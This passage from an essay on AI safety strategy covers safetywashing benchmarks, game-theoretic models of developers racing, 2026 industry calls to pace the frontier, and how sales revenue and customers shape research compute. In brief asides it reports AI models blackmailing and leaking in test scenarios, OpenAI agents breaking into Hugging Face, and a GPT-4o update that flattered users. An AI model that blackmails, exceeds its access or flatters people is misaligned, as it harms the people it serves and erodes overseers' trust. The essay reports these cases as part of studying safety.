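
Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half the safety benchmarks they studied rose strongly with capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model, report better scores and present this as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. Scores tended to rise with capability on tests of what a model knows about ethics, but often didn't on tests of how it behaves.

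Sometimes the result depends on the formula used. Two common measures of calibration check whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, which also rewards being right, had a 96 percent correlation with accuracy, while the other, which measures only the mismatch, had a 20 percent correlation. Labeling a benchmark as a test of safety or capability can also mislead. Researchers have used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to study the supervision of advanced AI, but Huang and colleagues used it to measure reasoning.

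A property can still matter even if it correlates highly with capability. If larger models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users are better off. But the improvement would probably have come anyway, so safety researchers may do more good by working on something else.

Later studies extend this result using different tests. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Models with more general knowledge did better on ordinary customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The second correlation shrank to −0.16 with 40 models, and it is unclear from the data whether that reflects a real change. Models with similar knowledge but different developers often differed in safety, so a developer's choices may matter a good deal.

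*PropensityBench* (2025) found almost no correlation (0.10) between how highly users rate a model and how well it avoids dangerous behaviour. Some newer models show a similar pattern. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but slightly lower on safety.

*LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers, reports that stronger models generally plan more safely, but it leaves out tasks the agents failed to carry out. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) found that, among 18 open models planning physical actions, larger models produced more safe plans, mostly because more of their plans worked at all. Their awareness of danger improved only about a sixth as fast as their ability to plan.

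### Two opposed conclusions

Some people conclude that capability research is good for safety. The 2022 post *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more* argues that safety research needs real systems to study, and that delaying capability research risks having it arrive in a burst once computers are faster. A commenter asks which would be better: ten years until AGI with the right kind of system available for only the last two, or six years with it available throughout.

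The answer depends on how much researchers can do without that system, and on whether capability research now makes later progress more gradual. Another commenter doubts that it does, in which case speeding up capability research is like sending every safety researcher into hibernation for a few years. A third compares AI experiments to building engines without sensors, where an engineer learns that the new engine runs surprisingly well but not why.

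This conclusion fits capability research that explains how systems work, or that gives safety researchers an early, still manageable version of what they will later have to make safe. It fits poorly when the research only makes an opaque system more capable. One commenter's example is evolving an AGI in a huge simulation, which would probably produce a mind that nobody understood.

The opposite conclusion is that safety researchers should avoid work that speeds up capability. Critics of RLHF say that companies needed something like it for their products anyway, so safety researchers could have left it to them and worked on the problems it doesn't solve. Christiano replies that doing useful work sooner still matters, and that safety researchers are too few to add much to capability by accident. But if developing RLHF early brought its safety benefits forward, it probably brought its commercial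 benefits forward too.

Avoiding safety work that may also make models more capable makes most sense when the main result would be a better product that companies are about to build anyway. It makes much less sense for jailbreak defences, filters for weapons knowledge or tools that monitor a model, which add little to what the model can do. A strict rule against such work would even stop safety researchers from trying to make models invent fewer facts, because customers want that too.

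### A test for a single project

A developer can judge a project by whether it would improve safety relative to capability, rather than sorting it into safety work or capability work. Ren and colleagues call this "differential safety progress". Carlsmith's scale measures safety and capability in the same units, so subtracting one from the other gives the margin between them. Suppose the capability frontier is at 40 and the top of the safety range is at 45. A project that moves them to 41 and 48 widens the margin from 5 to 7, so it passes. One that moves them to 44 and 47 narrows the margin to 3, so it fails, even though safety improved in absolute terms.

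Real projects have no common scale for comparing safety and capability gains, so the answer takes some judgement. A developer should count only what the project changes compared with what would have happened without it. Safety has to improve on tests whose scores don't simply rise with capability, preferably tests the training didn't target. Who gets the new capability also matters, since any rival can use a published method.

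Anthropic's training on ethical advice probably passes, because it greatly reduced blackmail and improved results on a separate alignment assessment. Filtering weapons knowledge out of the training data passes if the model keeps its other abilities and can't easily get the knowledge back. RLHF is a closer call. It passes if it made models noticeably more honest and brought AGI forward by only a week or two, but it may fail if ChatGPT set off a race that would otherwise have started much later.

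The answer can also depend on which earlier model is used as the baseline. In Huang's main experiment, training on reasoned refusals halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7 points, so it appears to pass. But the developer of a reasoning model is also responsible for the reasoning training. Compared with the model from before the reasoning training, the finished model is 15 points more accurate and gives harmful answers almost twice as often, so the project as a whole fails.

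## Does competition force a project to put capability first?

A project with no rivals could wait whenever its safety work fell behind, but one with rivals has to consider what they will do in the meantime. Several formal models show how competition can push developers to go faster, or take fewer precautions, than they would if they decided together. Their results differ on whether rivals can slow down without a rule that binds them all.

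### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine $n$ teams competing to build the first AI. Each team's ability, $c$, is a random number between 0 and $\mu$. Each team chooses a level of precautions, $s$, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest $c - s$ finishes first. Its AI works with probability equal to the winner's own $s$, and otherwise causes a disaster.

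A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, with $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$. Suppose both start with precautions of 0.9. A team that cuts its precautions to 0.89 raises its chance of winning by about 1 percentage point. Winning is worth about 0.9, so it gains about 0.009. The cost is an extra 1 percent chance of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, or 0.005. It makes the cut, its rival does the same, and they keep going until the gain no longer exceeds the cost. That happens at

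$$s = \frac{\mu}{en} = \frac{1}{1 \times 2} = 0.5.$$

(If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions.)

The chance of disaster is now 50 percent, and each team has a 25 percent chance of building an AI that works. Each would have had a 50 percent chance if both had taken full precautions, but neither team can bring that about alone. A team that took full precautions against a rival at 0.5 would win only one race in eight.

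Here is the chance of disaster for other cases with $\mu = 1$, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, $e = 0.5$ | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, $e = 1$ | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, $e = 0.5$ | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, $e = 1$ | 80% | 83% | 83% |

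More teams and more enmity between them both make a disaster more likely here. More surprisingly, so does information about the teams' capabilities, because teams that know they are weak gamble by taking few precautions, and a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

More teams can also make the race safer, but only in special conditions. If ability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own ability, adding teams makes a weak team less likely to win by taking risks. With $\mu = 5$ and $e = 0.5$, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent.

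I don't put much weight on these percentages, because the model leaves out time. Each team chooses once, can't respond to its rivals, and learns nothing that would make a later AI safer.

### Compute, capability and hazard

Gan's November 2026 model adds time. In it, a laboratory's capability, $F$, rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. If a laboratory has total compute $K$ and gives a share $x$ of it to capability research, its capability grows at the rate

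$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \theta e^{\rho F}\sqrt{xK}.$$

Because of the square root, quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed. The term $e^{\rho F}$ accounts for better models helping more with research, which makes research ten times as productive at the end of the takeoff as at the start. Gan sets the constant $\theta$ so that a laboratory with a 50 percent research share finishes in 18 months if total compute doubles every six months.

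For any other constant share $x$, in percent, the finishing time $T$ in months follows from

$$2^{T/12} = 1 + \sqrt{\frac{50}{x}}\left(2^{18/12} - 1\right).$$

At a research share of 25 percent, the right side is $1 + 1.41 \times 1.83 \approx 3.59$, which gives $T \approx 22.1$. Halving the share therefore adds only about four months. The slower laboratory has more chips when it reaches each later stage than the faster one had at that stage, which makes up for much of the cut.

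Safety knowledge, $S$, grows with time and with the safety share $s$, also in percent:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = 0.086\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{5}}\right) \text{ per month}.$$

When a laboratory devotes the baseline 5 percent of its compute to safety, half of its learning does not depend on that compute. Raising the share to 20 percent makes the laboratory learn 1.5 times as fast.

The hazard, or monthly rate of catastrophe, is

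$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\frac{dF}{dt}\right]e^{-S}.$$

The term $h(F)$ is the danger of using a model of a given capability for another month, and $k(F)\,dF/dt$ is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge shrinks both, and a year of research at the baseline share cuts them to about 36 percent of what they would otherwise be. If the hazard over the whole takeoff adds up to $H$, the probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$. At full speed $H$ is about 1.39, so the probability is 75 percent.

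Slowing down therefore leaves people exposed to each dangerous model for more months, but they know more about safety when the next one arrives. With Gan's numbers, the benefit of that knowledge outweighs the harm from longer exposure.

### Racing against a common rule

In the main version of the model, three laboratories compete for commercial leadership, and a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three stand to gain.

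Suppose one of them considers delaying another month. This lowers its expected payoff by about 2.75 percent, with 0.25 points coming from waiting longer for the money and 2.5 from being less likely to win the prize. The delay reduces only the danger from its own model, which is a third of the industry's total. So it accepts the delay only if a month's delay at all three laboratories would lower $H$ by at least $3 \times 0.0275$, or about 0.083. Under a common rule, all three slow down together and nobody loses ground, so a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers $H$ by at least 0.0025, which is 1/33 of the reduction a racing laboratory would require.

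| | Research share | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Giving more compute to safety helps much less than the common rule does. If every laboratory has to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, the risk falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. The racing laboratories give up some of the added safety to go faster, raising research to 75 percent of their compute. That leaves no compute for customers, whose payments the model doesn't count. Combining the same safety share with the common rule lowers the risk to 4.1 percent.

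The ideal common rule, though, would nearly halt capability research, leaving it 0.06 percent of compute and stretching the takeoff to almost six years. A rule that governments might more plausibly accept, with a delay of no more than a year, still leaves a 47 percent risk.

The risk falls much less if only one laboratory limits its research than if all three do. If one laboratory alone cuts its research to 0.06 percent, its two rivals slow from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent as large as it would be if all three adopted the same limit. A milder cut to 10 percent lowers the risk to 68 percent if one laboratory makes it and to 52 percent if all three do.

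Laboratories race because arriving early helps them win the prize and because each counts only part of the danger from its own research. If arriving early didn't help, research would fall to 0.33 percent of compute and the risk to 12 percent. If they still competed for the prize but each counted all the danger from its own research, they would put 3.1 percent into research and the risk would be 33 percent. Research also rises with the number of rivals. Two laboratories would each put in 11 percent of their compute, while four would put in everything left after the safety share.

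Gan also finds that if each laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so all would slow to the coordinated pace on their own. Real open-source releases come late and leave out private research. They also help foreign rivals, an effect the model does not include.

### What these numbers rest on

Gan presents his figures as a scenario rather than an estimate. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and both are judgements. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories put half their compute into research, then works out how strongly the prize must reward speed to make them do so. The model therefore can't show that real laboratories race this hard.

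No reward for speed makes 50 percent a stable choice if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months or the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. In the second case, impatience and the shared danger alone push laboratories past 50 percent. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimate of the risk is 5 to 10 percent, but those estimates weren't specifically for a takeoff at full speed, which would probably be more dangerous. When Gan assumes a risk at full speed of 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent. Racing laboratories still move too fast, but the gap in risk between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

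The choice between capability and safety depends most on how Gan assumes people learn about safety. If they learned nothing over time, delay would only add months of danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow anyone down. Gan also assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive whether the available models are weak or strong.

Like Goertzel and Bostrom, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks researchers can learn much more from capable systems. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying dangerous AI using the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If he is right, the best common rule would probably let developers move quickly through the early stages and make them slow down later. Gan's model can't be used to test this, because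 its laboratories have to keep the same research share throughout.

### Does more danger slow a race?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each choose a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. Meanwhile, a safety threshold rises at a steady speed $g$. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only if the more capable firm is above the threshold. This resembles Carlsmith's picture of a frontier and a safety range, except that the firms can't make the threshold rise faster.

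A firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrinks at rate $\beta$ with its rival's. In the simplest case, the hazard is a constant $\lambda$ whenever the leader is above the threshold, and the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

- If $\lambda < (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, racing is an equilibrium, and the firms can't sustain a safe pace.
- If $\lambda$ lies between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
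- If $\lambda > (1-g)\alpha$, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing isn't.

With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.3, the firms race. At 0.8, they may race or slow down, depending on what each expects of the other. At 1.2, a leader gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, making pacing easier to sustain. "Low" risk here means low compared with the profit from going faster, and the public might still find it intolerable.

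*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that firms race however large the catastrophe would be. In that model, a catastrophe hurts a firm equally whoever causes it, so its size doesn't affect whether the firm prefers to move first or let a rival do so. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down reduces the danger because its rival is still behind. The two results suggest that developers hold back because of danger only if doing so prevents it, rather than leaving a rival to create it a little later.

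In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In their model, adding firms increases both speed and risk. Beyond a critical number, the firms race even though each expects that reaching AGI would do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would also hit a firm that had dropped out, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

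Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer below the critical number of firms and more dangerous above it. A limit on compute could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only a few developers. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues are more hopeful about unilateral restraint than Gan. In their model, rivals slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution, whereas in Gan's main case, rivals don't react to a small cut by one laboratory and react only partly to a large one.

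### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the usual description of the race, in which everyone may be safer if all developers slow down together, but any that slows alone risks defeat. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, rejects the comparison and invites readers to enter their own probability of doom.

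The models support both views. The three laboratories in Gan's model face something like a prisoner's dilemma, since each would gain by speeding up if all had agreed to go slowly. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm does best by pacing if it expects its rival to pace, and by racing if it expects its rival to race. The problem there is trust, because neither firm wants to race, but a firm loses if it slows down and its rival doesn't. In one of their examples, the loss is only about 1.5 percent of the leader's payoff.

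The difference comes largely from whether rivals can see and respond to each other's actions. Gan's laboratories choose one research share for the whole takeoff, so they can't punish a rival that breaks an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other, and a firm that speeds up can start a race that leaves it worse off. But when firms can hide their newest models for a while, a firm that cheats can build a lead before anyone responds. In the middle range, the firms can then sustain pacing only if they discover cheating soon enough.

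Armstrong and colleagues found that information about ability makes a race more dangerous when nobody can respond to what they learn. A leader that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. The finding does not cover information about whether a rival is keeping to a slower pace, and a leader that can check this has a reason not to cut corners.

Competition doesn't always force a project to put capability first. It comes closest when the project has many rivals close behind, arriving early brings a large reward, and nobody can check what the others are doing. The leading AI companies face most of these conditions today.

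### What a lead is worth

In *Racing to the Precipice*, when every team knows the others' abilities, the leader's precautions equal its lead divided by the enmity between teams. The leader takes as much care as it can without letting the second team overtake it, so a larger lead allows more safety. With a lead of 0.3, it takes precautions of 0.3 if the enmity is 1 and 0.6 if the enmity is 0.5.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader sometimes even pauses until its rival catches up, after which both keep to the safe pace. It does this only if it expects the rival to slow down too and safety isn't too far behind. Otherwise it would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing.

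Gan's numbers give a rough estimate of how much a laboratory could reduce the risk of catastrophe by using its lead to slow down. If one of three racing laboratories slows its research enough to finish a month later, $H$ falls by about 0.0275, and the risk falls from 75 to about 74.3 percent. A three-month delay would lower the risk by only about two percentage points.

The estimate assumes that the laboratory slows down evenly throughout. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the risk falls in the last three months of a full-speed takeoff, so a laboratory that saved its lead to slow down in those months might reduce the risk by considerably more.

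Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives another reason to want a lead. He calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which a company's good practices push its rivals to adopt them too. For instance, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then take more interest in those practices. He thinks the strategy works better when Anthropic is ahead, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

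The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the strategy draws other companies into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers Anthropic's own practices far from adequate, so he thinks this is a poor trade-off, especially since Amodei accepts that a company in second place can also set an example.

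### Developers ask for a way to slow down

In 2026 several leading developers began to say publicly that the race was too fast. On June 4, Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, an essay on AI that designs and builds its own successors. It says that Anthropic's staff were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and warns that full self-improvement might make it easier to lose control of AI. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the company wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development".

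It offered to stop only if several well-resourced laboratories "in multiple countries, agree to stop under the same conditions" (Fortune, 2026). Gan's results give that condition some support, since one laboratory's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule does. Even so, a near-halt by one of three laboratories in his scenario lowers the risk by 18 percentage points.

In late July, a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The petition did not itself set a limit. Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark signed it. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* counts 1,224 signatures from employees of frontier developers and notes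 that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the petition.

The signatories said that competitive pressure kept any laboratory from slowing down alone. Yet Axios reports that OpenAI had just paused its model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. A developer can evidently stop for a while when something alarms it enough, which is roughly what one would expect from Fudenberg and Koh's model.

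In September, Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Outside evaluators could shorten the time a developer can hide its progress, which might make a later agreement on speed easier to keep.

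Amodei says pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. He believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. But in Gan's scenario, even the best rule that adds 12 months leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

### The accord and the antitrust problem

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29, 2026. The US president signed it with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. As Gan describes it, each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that these controls work, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of AI development.

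Gan concludes that the promises won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster. They could still make development safer at a given speed. But his result for a 25 percent safety share suggests that this benefit is limited, since racing laboratories speed up when safety improves. Turning the same promises into law would bind the companies to their audits without affecting their pace.

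An agreement on speed would also raise a legal problem. Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to compete less, and a joint slowdown is roughly that kind of agreement. Felstead (2026) warned in Lawfare in June that the law might prevent the coordinated pause Anthropic had brought up. Amodei likewise says some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

Gan notes that the accord may raise antitrust concerns even though its commitments don't cover speed, because its signatories plan to meet regularly to set safety standards. A government-imposed speed limit would avoid much of this problem, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than making a deal.

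### What a speed limit would measure

In late November, Amodei proposed laws that would include a limit on how fast AI can improve AI. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a small version of this limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

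Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He makes what he considers an optimistic assumption, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. The waits would then total 84 days. Gan's figures also suggest a small effect. If the six-week training delay made one of his three laboratories finish six weeks later, the risk would fall by about one percentage point.

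Evaluators inside a company could fairly easily check whether it had observed a waiting period. Limits on training compute look even simpler, but developers could still make models more capable by finding better algorithms.

A cap on the size of training runs could therefore leave much of the race unrestricted. Gan's common rule would cover more, because it limits all compute used for capability research, including experiments with new algorithms. But inspectors would have to tell capability research from safety research, and methods such as RLHF belong to both.

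### Do the companies mean it?

Some critics doubt that companies in the lead should have any say over the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) makes a similar point about the June essay, which came days after Anthropic reportedly filed to go public at a valuation close to $1 trillion.

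Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2026), proposes a test of a leader's sincerity. The laboratory with the best model could agree not to use it for frontier research while letting everyone else use it. He argues that the frontier would then stop advancing and the leader wouldn't gain power over the rest. Anthropic was doing the opposite by keeping its best model for its own research. Howard doesn't want a slowdown. His proposal assumes that rivals couldn't overtake the leader by using its model, which seems doubtful.

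The companies may be sincere even if they are acting in their own interest. Bueno de Mesquita argues that firms may support industry-wide rules because the rules relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety. A developer that fears a catastrophe and one that wants to protect its position could both ask for the same rule, particularly if it would preserve their lead, so we can't infer their motives from their public statements.

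A better test is how much a developer loses by limiting its own speed while its rivals keep going, and so far Anthropic seems to have lost fairly little. Parekh notes that its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news of the waiting period. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors don't appear to have expected the limits to make the company lose its lead.

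## Do commercial products help or hinder an AGI project?

Today's AGI projects compete to win customers as well as to build AGI. Customers bring in money for compute, and developers learn where a model fails from how customers use it. But serving them takes compute and staff away from research, and customers may leave if a rival releases a better model first.

Products and AGI research fit together better now than they did at Webmind, whose document sorter didn't use its AI Engine. A company that sells access to a language model is selling its most advanced system, or something close to it, so nearly any gain in capability improves the product. Safety research brings a commercial benefit only when customers notice the difference. A product can therefore greatly speed up an AGI project while also tilting its priorities towards capability.

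### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and called it a research preview. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the industry research group Epoch AI, the launch set off the AI boom, and Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled the next year. OpenAI's data centre capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Its chips also improved, so its computing power grew even more, about 17-fold, Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

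Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, but had let few people outside the company use it. Within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, Google's managers declared a "code red". The company announced a public chatbot in February 2023, and in April it merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, under Demis Hassabis. DeepMind, which had mostly done research until then, now had to build the models for Google's products. Hassabis said in 2025 that if he'd had his way, AI would have stayed in the laboratory for longer, with more work on scientific problems.

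Jan Leike, who jointly led the team to which OpenAI had pledged 20 percent of its compute, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He wasn't neutral, since he had lost arguments over resources, but he was well placed to see how OpenAI settled them. He also didn't object to products as such, since he went on to join Anthropic, which sells them too.

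Ilya Sutskever led the team with Leike and left in the same week. He was OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the Toronto researchers behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Ilya Sutskever*, he complained more about a lack of ideas than about safety. He thinks companies love scaling (training larger models on more data) because it is a low-risk investment, whereas research may produce nothing. In his view, scaling "sucked out all the air in the room", until there were more companies than ideas.

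Products aren't the only reason laboratories pursued scaling. Sutskever dates the age of scaling from 2020, when GPT-3 showed what a larger model could do, two years before ChatGPT. A laboratory that wanted only capability might have scaled just as eagerly. ChatGPT mainly brought in money for scaling and gave rivals a reason to hurry.

### Who gets the compute

OpenAI still used most of its compute for research and development in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that it spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and about $1.8 billion, or 26% of the total, running models for users. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final training runs of released models at only about $500 million, or 7% of the total. The remaining 66% went mostly to experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released.

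These figures are rough. They come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the numbers for the last quarter of that year are projections. Epoch also had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years. The figures presumably leave out the compute Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

In 2025 OpenAI's spending on compute rose from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), with that year's total split about equally between users and research. Spending on users grew about 4.5-fold, while spending on research grew by about 60 percent.

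Epoch AI has also broken down spending at Anthropic and at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they sold shares in January 2026. The last column of the table roughly measures how far products pay for research. It compares a company's revenue, minus the cost of compute used to serve customers, with the cost of compute used for research, and ignores salaries and all other costs.

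| Company and period | Compute for research and development | Compute for customers | Customers' share | Share of research compute that sales could cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5bn | $1.8bn | 26% | 38% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8bn | about $8bn | about 50% | about 60% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | 40% | 44% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142m | $38m | 21% | 11% |
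| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183m | $9m | 5% | 10% |

The smaller companies gave customers a much smaller share of their compute, but they depended on investors, who paid for nearly all of their research because the companies had few sales. OpenAI relied on investors too. Its reported accounts for 2025, cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion.

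Anthropic's newest figures look very different. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure of every kind, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Its customers were now paying for all of its compute, including the research. Gan's reading of the accounts, that at most 27 to 38 percent of the compute went to those customers, suggests that research kept its share or even gained while sales exploded. (The 2025 and 2026 estimates use different methods, so the comparison is loose.)

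Anthropic's revenue is the best evidence that products can help. No investor or donor gave SIAI or Webmind anything close to what Anthropic's customers now pay in a week. But the money funds research in general, and these accounts don't show how much of it is spent on safety.

### What more customers leave over

Suppose customers start with a share $i$ of a company's compute. If total compute then grows by a factor $g$ and customers' use of it by a factor $c$, the compute left for research grows by a factor of

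$$\frac{g - ci}{1 - i}.$$

OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If half of the 2025 total went to customers, this is what different rates of growth would leave:

| Growth in spending on customers | Spent on customers | Left for research | Research compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $16bn | $34bn | 4.1 times |
| 3 times | $24bn | $26bn | 3.1 times |
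| 4 times | $33bn | $17bn | 2.1 times |
| 5 times | $41bn | $9bn | 1.1 times |
| 6 times | $49bn | $1bn | 0.1 times |

Another year of 4.5-fold growth, like 2025, would leave about $13 billion, which is 1.6 times as much as the year before but only about a quarter of the total. If 9 percent of research compute went to safety, as in Gan's reference case, safety would get about $3 billion in the top row and $100 million in the bottom row.

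A company can prevent this by raising prices, limiting how much people use its models, making them cheaper to run, or using revenue from extra sales to buy more chips. The problem is worst when demand rises faster than anyone can build data centres. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices in the third quarter of 2026, according to the investor research site Sacra, and the ratio of its revenue to its spending on compute and infrastructure fell from 2.08 to 1.72.

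Compute counted as research may also serve the product. Sutskever says that a company with customers needs a large staff of engineers and salespeople, and that much of its research goes into product features. MiniMax, for example, earned about a third of its 2025 revenue from its Hailuo video generators, which aren't an obvious step towards AGI. Denain and Wu estimate, though with uncertainty, that one of them, Hailuo 02, used about 40 percent of the compute for MiniMax's final training runs.

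Customers also affect when a model is released. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it was getting better returns from refining a model after its initial training. Scaling up that refinement would have taken more time, and Epoch AI thinks market pressure probably persuaded OpenAI not to wait. If so, commercial pressure can lead a company to release a less ambitious model sooner instead of building the most capable one it can.

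A company that sells its models can see its growth slow quickly when they fall behind its rivals'. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 45 percent, to $16.8 billion, and treats this as a slowdown. Mowshowitz attributes it partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. He also puts the company's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. To meet them, Anthropic needs many more customers than it has now, and holding back a model those customers want will be expensive.

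### What a developer learns from users

Developers also learn from how people use their products. Most of the requests that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT came from people who were already using its models, so the training covered what people actually asked for. More broadly, Patel can't think of another branch of engineering in which people made something safe mostly by thinking about it. Aeroplanes crash less often than they did decades ago, and bugs in Linux are harder to find, because people used both and fixed the failures they noticed. He sees no reason why AGI should be different.

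Sutskever has moved towards this view. He told Patel that he now puts more weight on releasing AI gradually and early. His main reason is that most people, including most of those who build it, find powerful AI very hard to imagine. People change how they behave when they see what an AI can do, but few are convinced by reading an essay about it. He expects that companies will become much more "paranoid" about safety once their systems feel powerful to them, and that governments and the public will want action.

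An episode at OpenAI shows that users of a commercial product can reveal faults in a model, but that training on their feedback can also contribute to those faults. On April 25, 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Its own tests had missed the problem, although some expert testers had felt that something was off. OpenAI also said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably made the flattery worse.

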